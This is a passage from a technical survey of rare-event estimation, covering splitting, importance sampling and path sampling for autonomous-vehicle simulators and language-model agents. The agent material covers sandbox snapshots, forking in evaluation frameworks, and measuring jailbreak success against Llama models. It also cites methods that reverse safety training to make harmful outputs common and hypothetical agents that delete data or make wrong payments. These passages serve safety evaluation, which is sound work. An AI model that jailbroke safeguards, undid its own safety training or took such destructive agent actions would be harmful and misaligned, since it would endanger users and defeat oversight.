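The comparison also overstates the savings. Crude Monte Carlo would need at most about 11 million episodes for serious injuries and 117 million for critical ones to match the relative spread of the splitting runs. For the same relative spread, splitting therefore reduces the number of episodes by a factor of at most about 110 for serious injuries and 1,200 for critical ones, whereas the episode counts in the comparison differ by a factor of 2,000.

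Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, also make small changes to an episode's complete list of random inputs, but without levels. They assume the system under test is deterministic or the tester can make it so. A reinforcement-learning search first finds a likely failure. Chains of small changes then sample a series of distributions between ordinary episodes and failures, and they calculate the failure probability from the sampled episodes' distances to failure.

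The test case was a drone that fails if random disturbances push it down by more than 15 metres in five steps. The probability of failure is 9.9 × 10⁻¹². After 100,000 episodes of search and 10 million of sampling, the estimate was 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error equivalent to a factor of 1.8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates averaged about 0.7 standard errors too high, or about 50% at this precision. Walter's formula implies that splitting would need about 39,000 episodes for the same precision, if 20 moves per replacement were enough.

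Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, discussed 17 studies of driving-system tests with 21 practitioners at a car company. One of the studies, by Ji and colleagues (2025), applied subset simulation to scenarios learned from real traffic. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, and that a key limitation was the large number of inputs needed to describe a scenario.

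Many inputs cause difficulty when they must all stay close to their old values for the episode to remain above the level. Changing an input that hardly affects the score does no harm, so a large number of inputs is not a problem in itself. Norden and colleagues improved on crude Monte Carlo with 426 inputs.

### Why long episodes are harder

Rerunning a long episode with small changes to its random inputs at every step can easily lose a near miss. Suppose a near miss occurs at the end of 100 seconds, and a small change to the inputs in any one second has a 3% chance of preventing it. If the program changes the inputs for every second, the near miss survives with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a 1,000-second episode, the probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. A branched copy keeps everything before the crossing unchanged, so it always starts from the near miss.

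Smaller changes preserve the near miss more often but explore more slowly. If the chance of losing the near miss is proportional to the size of the change, an episode ten times as long needs changes a tenth as large. A random walk with steps a tenth as large needs 100 times as many steps to travel as far, and each step reruns an episode ten times as long. The amount of simulation therefore rises about a thousandfold. Chaos increases it further, because a tiny change to an early input can have a large effect by the end.

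When a simulator takes its random numbers in order from one list, a small change can also turn into a large one. Suppose a slight change makes one more car arrive in a traffic simulator. The extra car uses the next number on the list, and everything after it gets a number intended for something else. Assigning each number to a fixed purpose and time step prevents this.

Replay is usually better than whole-episode splitting if the inputs arrive step by step and the simulator reports when the score crossed the level. Whole-episode splitting is for simulators that draw all their randomness at the start, as in the OpenPilot test, or that return only a final score. If a simulator with step-by-step inputs returns only a final score, the program can choose a time at random, redraw the independent inputs after it, and reject the new episode if its score is below the level.

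Importance sampling is another option if the program can set each disturbance and read the simulator's state, even if it cannot restore that state. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this access to search for likely failures, choosing each disturbance based on the current state. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) use the same access to estimate the failure probability in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, because they found that existing importance sampling methods did not scale to long episodes.

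### Why one seed is not enough

A single integer seed also determines the whole episode, but unlike an input vector, it cannot be adjusted to make a small change to the episode, because a good generator produces unrelated sequences from neighbouring seeds. Seed 1,001 may give a quiet drive even if seed 1,000 gave a near miss. Every proposed change to the seed is therefore a new draw from the full set of episodes.

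In the one-in-a-million example, only one episode in 100,000 gets past the fifth level, so producing one new sample for the last stage takes about 10⁵ episodes. Producing one sample for each of the six stages takes 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁵ = 111,111 episodes. With 5,400 samples per stage, the total is 600 million episodes, six times as many as crude Monte Carlo needs.

A program that made only 20 attempts per copy would have a 0.02% chance of finding a new seed above the fifth level. Nearly all its copies would stay identical, so it would run many extra episodes for an estimate little better than the crude one from its first sample.

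The size of the seed matters too. A simulator with a 16-bit seed has only 65,536 possible episodes. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, there is a 94% chance that none of them fails, in which case a tester who ran every seed would conclude that failure was impossible.

If the tester can replace the simulator's random-number library with one that reads from a supplied list, they can set each random number as a separate input instead of setting only the seed. This makes whole-episode splitting possible.

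### When the same inputs give different scores

The method so far assumes S is a fixed function. If the tester cannot control all the noise, the same vector can score above the level in one run and below it in the next.

The loop still works if the program treats the noise as an extra input that it redraws with every proposal. It runs each changed vector once, with whatever noise occurs, and accepts or rejects it on the resulting score. If it rejects the proposal, the old vector keeps its old score, however lucky, because the noise behind that score was part of the episode. The noise must be independent from run to run and have the same distribution throughout. The result is then the failure probability with the noise included.

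Mixing scores from different runs invalidates the probability estimate. Suppose the program reruns each episode five times and keeps the best score. If the outcome depends only on noise, a 10% chance of passing the first level becomes 41%.

Rerunning the survivors before testing them against the next level causes the opposite error, because many of them passed by luck. In the extreme case where the inputs have no effect, only one rerun in 100 passes the second level, one in 1,000 the third, and so on. The product over six levels is 10⁻²¹ instead of 10⁻⁶.

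Keeping lucky scores also gives the wrong answer if the noise comes from the test machine and would be absent from the deployed system. Suppose the true score has a standard normal distribution and failure means exceeding 4.75, which has a probability of one in a million. If the machine adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, splitting tends to keep episodes in which that noise was high, and the estimate converges to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Averaging nine runs of each vector would reduce the excess from 160% to about 12%, but would require nine times as many runs.

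Uncontrolled noise limits the gain even when it is handled correctly. The program can adjust the inputs gradually, but the right noise has to occur by chance.

### Setting only the starting conditions

In the earlier icy-road example, a car fails only if ice and a gust coincide, each with probability 0.001. If the tester can choose the road but not the wind, the program can run only icy episodes and multiply the fraction that fail by 0.001, the probability of ice. Reaching a 10% error then takes about 100,000 episodes instead of 100 million. Choosing the starting conditions reduces the number of episodes needed only if those conditions affect the chance of failure.

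This estimate omits failures on dry roads. If those have a probability of 10⁻⁷, the estimate will be about 9% too low, and running more icy episodes will not reveal the error. The program should therefore sample every possible start with nonzero probability and weight each episode by its true probability divided by its probability of selection.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies importance sampling to the starting conditions of a simulated car that must brake behind another. The failures had a total probability of 0.00845 and occupied a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe starting conditions. The importance sampling result approached this probability quickly, while a bound from ordinary sampling varied widely. In a second example, with a quadrotor, the learned failure region missed some actual failures.

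### When the tester can set nothing

If the tester can only start episodes and watch them, crude Monte Carlo is the only unbiased estimator available. If n independent episodes contain no failures, the estimate is zero, but the result still gives an upper bound. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. At 95% confidence, the failure probability is below 3/n.

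A thousand episodes without a failure therefore show only that p is below 0.003. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million episodes without a failure, or about 35 days at one second each. If exactly one episode fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4.7 million episodes to show that p is below 10⁻⁶.

A system that only just meets the target will probably fail such a test. If p is exactly 10⁻⁶, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in three million episodes. If p is 10⁻⁷, the chance is still 26%.

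The same arithmetic applies on real roads. If a fatal crash occurs once per 100 million miles, showing that a car does no worse takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock (2016), quoted by Norden and colleagues, likewise state that demonstrating the safety of autonomous vehicles would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

The bound requires independent episodes from the same distribution, and it applies to only one version of the software. A developer who fixes a bug after a failure has to start counting again, because the earlier episodes tested a different system.

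If the simulator reports a score, the tester could fit a curve to the near misses and extrapolate to failure. The estimate then depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. In the OpenPilot test, the probability fell steeply at a time to collision of about one second, so a curve fitted only to milder encounters could have been badly wrong.

### Resuming from an approximate state

Some simulators, such as CARLA, cannot restore an episode exactly but let the tester build a similar scene. Splitting from such scenes takes about as much computation as ordinary branching, but the lost state biases the estimate, as described earlier.

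The estimate is correct only if the scenes restored at each level, as a group, have the same distribution of futures as the original episodes had when they crossed that level. This holds if the lost state has no effect on the future once the restored variables are known, or if the program redraws the lost state from its distribution among episodes that crossed that level with the same restored variables. Similar positions and realistic-looking traffic are not enough to show that either condition holds.

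A tester can compare restored episodes with uninterrupted ones, but the cost rises quickly with the level. To keep the total error from five restores within a factor of 1.5, each may change the chance of reaching the next level by at most about 8%. Detecting a change from 0.1 to 0.108 takes about 20,000 episodes per group. Without exact branching, every uninterrupted episode has to reach the level from the start:

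| Level | Episodes needed to collect 20,000 crossings |
|---|---|
| First | 200,000 |
| Second | 2 million |
| Third | 20 million |
| Fourth | 200 million |
| Fifth | 2 billion |

By the fourth level, the check takes twice as much computation as estimating p by crude Monte Carlo. The tester can therefore check the first levels by experiment, but trusting the later ones requires knowing what the restore loses and why the loss does not matter. It is plausible that the loss does not matter for a drone in open air with no delayed commands. This is much less plausible for a car in traffic, where episodes may reach the last levels because of an unusual plan or fault that the restore erases.

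Approximate restores are safer when used to search for failures. If the tester can set the random inputs, they can then use importance sampling to run complete episodes from the start, drawing inputs like those that led to the failures more often and weighting the results to correct for this. Failures caused only by a faulty restore disappear, because no uninterrupted episode reproduces them.

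## Branching language-model agents and their environments

Restoring an agent built on a language model means restoring both the model, which computes each reply from the text it receives, and the environment of files, running programs and outside services that the agent's tools act on. Analysts can usually copy the model's part exactly and with little effort. The environment takes more work, and some of it may be impossible to copy.

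### Transcripts as snapshots

With fixed weights and sampling settings, a language model's full state is the text so far, so a stored prefix of the transcript is a complete snapshot. To branch, the program sends the same prefix to the server several times, and the server samples a continuation each time. Servers cache intermediate results to avoid reprocessing a long prefix, but the snapshot can omit these results because the model can recompute them.

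The transcript that the analyst sees may still be incomplete:

- **Withheld reasoning.** Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the server feeds the full reasoning back to the model on later turns, a copy rebuilt from the visible messages lacks it. Some interfaces return the reasoning in encrypted form, and the program can save that and send it back.
- **Memory stores.** An agent may keep notes in a file or database and read them later. The snapshot must include the notes, and each copy needs its own store, or one copy's notes will influence the others.
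- **Changes by the provider.** A provider may update a model or route requests to a different one while a study is running. Suppose the old model passes each of six levels with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.05. Their failure probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A study that changes models after the third level would report 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, which is wrong for both.
- **Text in place of tokens.** The same text can correspond to different sequences of tokens, particularly if the cut falls inside a word. Saving the tokens themselves avoids this.

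The server normally draws new random numbers for every request, so copies of a snapshot differ without any reseeding. They become identical if the program sends a fixed seed with each request and the server uses it. Caching can also make them identical. Many test programs store replies to save money and return the stored reply when a request is repeated, so ten copies of a snapshot would all take the same next action.

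### Branching in the middle of a response

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* tests this kind of branching on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The rare event is a story that a separate classifier rates as highly toxic. At regular checkpoints, the program sorts the unfinished stories into bins and evens out the number in each bin, as in other weighted ensemble simulations. Each run had a budget of 14,336 samples. For one prompt, 1,048,576 directly sampled stories gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

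The results depended heavily on how the program sorted the unfinished stories. The last column shows how many direct samples one sample of the method was worth:

| Basis for sorting | Mean of 40 runs | Standard deviation of one run | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Toxicity rating throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| The model's internal activations at first, then the toxicity rating | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |

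A toxicity rating is not very informative when a story is only a few words long, so sorting by it from the start did worse than not branching at all. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text, gave an earlier signal.

Even the best version in the table has a relative error of about 160% per run. With five levels of probability 0.1 and an ideal score, the same number of partial responses would give a relative error of about 13%. The close agreement between 1.29 and 1.24 is partly luck, because the reference comes from only 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of about 28%. Still, only about 3% of the method's runs returned zero, whereas direct sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time.

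The same paper tested Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, on harmful requests that it usually refuses. The probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, and each run used 1,024 samples. If the reported ± figures are standard deviations, the method was less than half as variable as direct sampling for the rarest of three categories. It was slightly more variable for the other two, which is unsurprising because direct sampling produces those events dozens of times per run.

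A good score is even harder to find for an agent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a combination of tool calls that deletes important data. It is easy to tell whether the data was deleted, but there is no natural measure of how close an unfinished transcript has come to deleting it. An analyst might count the permissions the agent has obtained, or ask another model to rate the danger.

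### Path sampling with TinyStories

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid scoring partial text. They adapted transition path sampling, a method from chemical physics, to TinyStories-8M, a smaller model of the same family. Their program keeps one complete response and changes it repeatedly:

1. Choose a random position in the response and discard everything after it.
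2. Let the model generate a new ending.
3. Compute the quantity of interest for the new response, o′, and compare it with the old value, o.
4. Accept the new response with probability min(1, e^(−λ(o′ − o))). Otherwise keep the old one.

The constant λ sets the bias. With λ = −1, the program always accepts a response with a higher value of o, and accepts a drop of 2 with probability e⁻², or about 14%. In the long run, each response appears in proportion to its ordinary probability multiplied by e^(−λo). Because this bias is known, the statistical method MBAR can combine runs at several values of λ to recover the unbiased distribution. The acceptance rule assumes completions of equal length, which here was 100 tokens. If lengths vary, it needs an extra factor, the old length divided by the new.

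Dorman and colleagues measured the log-probability that the model assigns to its own completion and the automated readability index, which estimates from word and sentence lengths how old a reader must be to understand a text. A children's story written at a university reading level counts as a rare failure of this model.

For each quantity, the path sampling estimate used about 8 million completions plus 200,000 direct samples, and the comparison used 4.2 million direct samples. Path sampling regenerates only about half of each completion, so both methods used roughly 400 million tokens. Direct sampling on this scale seldom finds anything rarer than one in 4 million. Path sampling estimated densities orders of magnitude lower, and its confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates. The least readable completions were often highly repetitive.

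The tail estimates are rough. When Dorman and colleagues compared full chains with the first half of each chain, some estimates changed by almost their own size, so they concluded that the values were probably of the right order of magnitude. Direct sampling cannot check these estimates because it produced no samples that far into the tail. Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events whose probabilities they had established independently, and it found no events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the method's small local changes, which make isolated groups of responses hard to reach. A chain can approach an extreme readability value step by step because readability changes gradually as words get longer, but there may be no such path to an event that depends on one unusual phrase.

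This method is path sampling rather than splitting, because it has no levels or population of copies and does not multiply conditional probabilities. It needs a score only for complete responses, but successive responses resemble each other, and the estimate is correct only in the limit of long chains. Like splitting, it restarts from a prefix. Dorman and colleagues point out that, for plain text, path sampling needs only the model's completions and not its weights, although the interface must be able to continue a half-written response. For an agent with tools, cutting at a random point would require a snapshot of the environment at every step.

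### Identical requests, different replies

Identical requests to a model on a shared server often produce different replies, even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

In a 2025 article quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab attributed differing replies to the same request mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can switch their order, and the replies then diverge. Many people had blamed parallel processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but according to the article, the usual computation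 for a reply contains no step whose result depends on that order. Thinking Machines released code whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size.

These differences do little harm when the agent samples its replies, because splitting does not need reproducible episodes and the effect of rounding is normally tiny compared with the randomness of sampling. Rounding also cannot change earlier parts of the episode, because the program resends the saved text instead of regenerating it.

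At temperature zero, rounding noise can make copies differ, but it does not make them reliably independent. The noise depends on other customers' requests, and copies sent together may land in similar batches and receive the same reply. If the deployed agent will run at temperature zero on the same kind of server, the noise is part of its behaviour, and crude Monte Carlo runs spread over different times of day would include it. Splitting would gain little from it, because most copies would behave like their parents at least until the next near-tie.

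Rounding matters more for importance sampling, which multiplies ratios of token probabilities, than for splitting, which computes its weights from counts of copies and doesn't need those probabilities. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has an independent error with standard deviation 0.01. After 1,000 tokens, the error in the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a typical weight is wrong by about a third.

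### What the environment adds

A coding agent can leave half-written files, a running test server and rows in a database, and deleting its last few messages does not undo any of this. The environment also includes any simulated users and other agents, each with its own transcript and perhaps a private goal. Even an otherwise perfect copy can behave differently from the original because of clocks. If a login expires after an hour, a snapshot resumed the next day will get an error that the original would not have.

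A rollback has to restore files and running processes together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring only the files leaves a running process holding contents in memory that are no longer on disk, while restoring only the process leaves it working on files that have since changed. The paper reports that SWE-agent and OpenHands, two widely used coding agents, reset the code repository with the version-control tool Git, which does not restore running processes.

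Dong and colleagues compared several ways of saving an agent's sandbox, the isolated computer in which its tools run. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly, and Firecracker is a program that runs them. The first three rows give typical ranges. The last three are average times that they measured while an agent searched for software repairs:

| Method | Saves files | Saves running processes | Time to save | Time to restore |
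|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes | No | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Docker container image, with restart | Yes | No | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Firecracker microVM snapshot | No | Yes | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CubeSandbox | Yes | Yes | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

A Firecracker snapshot holds the machine's memory but not its disk, which needs a separate copy taken at the same moment. E2B reports that a full memory copy takes about 4 seconds per gibibyte, so a machine with 8 gibibytes would take about half a minute. The time in the table is much shorter because E2B saved only what had changed.

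DeltaBox makes more use of the fact that each step changes little of the agent's state. In the software-repair runs, one step changed on average 12% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. To save a state, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty one on top for later changes. It also forks the agent's process and leaves the duplicate paused. To restore the state, it switches back to the old layers and forks the paused duplicate. If DeltaBox has removed the duplicate to free memory, it restores from a CRIU process checkpoint instead, which takes about 9 milliseconds. DeltaBox saves the state while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so saving adds no delay.

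Tree search, which may return to an earlier state after almost every action, benefits most from this speed. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with the older systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox. Splitting restores states far less often. The one-in-a-million example needs 27,000 restores, which would take about 3 hours with E2B and under a minute with DeltaBox. Its 32,400 partial episodes would take about 112 days of machine time if each needs five minutes of work by the agent. Even the slowest method that Dong and colleagues measured, copying the files and repeating every earlier action, would add only about four and a half days, at 14.2 seconds per restore. An analyst using splitting should therefore choose a snapshot method for its completeness rather than its speed.

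Virtual machines restored from the same snapshot start with the same state in the operating system's random number generator, unless the host signals that they are copies and the operating system reseeds the generator.

### What agent frameworks copy when they fork

An agent framework's "fork" function may copy much less than an operating system's fork, or deliberately change what it copies. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime system for agents that does the latter. Its checkpoints hold the processes, messages, tool information and any actions that the model has chosen but the system has not yet carried out. They exclude the model provider's state, so if an operator changes the provider's settings between the checkpoint and the fork, the copies run with the new settings.

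A fork in *Agent libOS* discards pending actions and removes expired, revoked and limited-use permissions. These rules are sensible for security, since copying an agent should not multiply a one-time permission, but they can invalidate a splitting estimate. For example, if failure means deleting the wrong directory and the agent has a one-time permission to delete, none of the copies will have that permission. None of them can fail, so the estimate is zero.

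Discarding a pending action can be harmless, because a model that chooses again from the same transcript redraws the action with the right probabilities. But it is a mistake if the discarded action took the episode past the level. For example, if the score rose because the agent proposed a dangerous command, a copy without that command starts from a state that has not crossed the level. The analyst can avoid this by saving the proposed command or by counting a crossing only after the command has run.

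Inspect, an evaluation framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute, has a `fork` function that gives each branch its own copy of the task state, which contains the messages and a store of saved values. The sandbox where the tools run is a separate object, so copying the task state may not copy it, and branches that share a sandbox can overwrite each other's files. A quick test for sharing is to have one branch create a file, start a process and change a database entry, then look for these changes from another branch.

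### A package install and a call that cannot be undone

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a shop's order-handling program. It installs a software package, starts a local web server, and asks an outside delivery company to send a parcel. The company cannot recall a parcel once it has left. The episode then reaches the first level, and the splitting program makes ten copies of it.

Restoring only the code repository with Git would leave the web server running with old data in memory. The package might also stay at whatever version the last copy left behind, because package managers often install outside the repository. A full virtual-machine snapshot, which saves memory and disk together, restores both. DeltaBox keeps many branches in one virtual machine, and Dong and colleagues state that the branches share the operating-system kernel and all files outside the managed repository. If the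 package is in a shared directory and one copy upgrades it, the other copies get the upgrade too. With replay, the package source may offer a newer version by the time the program repeats the install. Specifying the exact version, or installing from a local archive, prevents this.

The parcel is not much of an obstacle, because splitting never needs to undo what happened before the branch. Every copy should begin after the agent has sent the parcel, with the company's reply already in the transcript. Only replay would repeat the request and send another parcel for every copy, and the program can prevent this by returning the recorded reply instead of making a live call.

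The copies can interfere with each other when they contact the company again. Suppose the next level is redirecting the parcel to a wrong address, which each copy would do with probability 0.1, and that the company allows one redirection per parcel. All ten copies refer to the same parcel, so if they run one after another, the first to redirect it prevents the others from doing so. At most one copy can succeed, and the chance that one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the measured probability averages about 0.065 instead of 0.1. If each of the five restores in a six-level run caused the same loss, the final estimate would be about 8.5 times too low. The estimate could also be too high if a rejected request led the agent to try something more dangerous.

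Dong and colleagues note that a sandbox cannot reverse such remote operations by itself and list three forms of help: transactions in the service, delayed outputs and compensating actions. Their value for splitting varies:

- A transaction works if the service can give each copy a private version of its data and discard it later. Many services offer test accounts, but the program also has to copy the account's current contents into a new one for each branch.
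- A delayed output stays in a queue until the episode ends. This suits an email that nobody answers, but not a request whose reply affects the agent's next action.
- A compensating action, such as a refund, restores the balance but leaves two entries in the account history. A later copy may read them and behave differently.

The safest choice is to simulate the service inside the sandbox, so that the snapshot includes its state. The resulting estimate is for an agent that uses the simulated service, and its accuracy depends on how closely the simulation matches the real service. When the failure is the outside call itself, such as a payment to the wrong person, a simple simulation may be enough. The program can intercept the call, record a failure and end the episode, so the simulation doesn't have to include what the service does next.

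Keeping live services out of the test is also safer. In the one-in-a-million example, about 540 of the 5,400 continuations in the last stage fail, and with a live service each failure would be a real wrong payment.

### Splitting on activations and embeddings

Several newer methods apply splitting to language models without resuming an episode midway. They are related to splitting over whole inputs, but some explore the model's internal numerical values instead of text.

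*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random input text makes a chosen token the model's most probable next one. Its method, GA-AMLS, first runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the final layer's activations, a list of 512 numbers per input in the models studied. It then fits a probability distribution to these lists. The score is the target token's margin over the most probable other token, and the event occurs when this margin reaches zero. GA-AMLS runs adaptive splitting on the activations, moving the copies in small random steps, as whole-episode splitting does with input vectors. Computing a score requires only the model's last step, so the splitting stage doesn't need to run text through the other layers.

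The tests covered models with one, two and four layers, using 256 tokens for each of eight kinds of input. The true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, were estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs per kind. GA-AMLS had a lower squared error on a logarithmic scale than QLD, the strongest earlier method, for all three models. QLD did better when the measure penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The comparison is least certain for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in the reference sample.

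The main weakness of GA-AMLS is its fitted distribution, which treats the rescaled activations as independent of one another. Splitting converges to the probability under that distribution, so more runs do not correct a poor fit. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to this poor fit. The method also needs direct access to the model's activations and output weights. It estimates probabilities only for a single token, so it cannot yet estimate how often an agent fails over a long task.

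*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an input or a response. It learns from labelled examples where failures lie among the embeddings and uses closeness to that region as the score for subset simulation. It was first tested on an image classifier that misread slightly altered handwritten digits. The average failure probability was about 0.4%, and SCARCE's mean absolute error was roughly 400–500 times smaller than that of a standard version of subset simulation, which overestimated the probability by a factor of 2.4. Crude Monte Carlo can also easily estimate the probability of failures this common.

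Their second test concerned jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. One model attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 20 turns, and a third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the responses. SCARCE used the judge's activations, so it requires access to the internals of the judge but not of the model under test. Wang and colleagues report a mean relative error of 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

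This test is weaker evidence for rare-event estimation than it appears. The attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time, and the probabilities became small only because Wang and colleagues multiplied these success rates by an assumed share of attackers among all users, as low as one in 1,000. At a success rate of 15%, running about 570 attacks without splitting would measure the rate with a 10% relative error, and multiplying it by the same share would give the rare probability.

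The calibration also supplies part of the answer. SCARCE estimates the probability of a substitute event A, that the embedding lies close to known failures, and multiplies it by precision divided by recall. Precision is the share of A that consists of true failures T, and recall is the share of T that falls within A. Their ratio is

P(T | A) / P(A | T) = P(T) / P(A).

Any labelled data from the target distribution that we can use to estimate this ratio, we can therefore also use to estimate P(T) directly. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% with the old calibration and 2.9% after they remeasured the ratio.

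Providers often give no access to their models' activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and complete responses. It moves through a continuous space of prompts, converts each point to the nearest tokens, and raises the required severity of the response level by level. Many neighbouring points convert to the same prompt, so if the model always gives that prompt the same response, the points' scores tie and the program must weight the ties correctly.

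Importance sampling is the main alternative for estimating the probability of rare responses to a fixed prompt. Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights to make failures common, then correct for the change. They tested this on events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reach probabilities of about 10⁻⁵ by reversing the effect of safety training. Their method requires the model's next-token probabilities from before and after that training.
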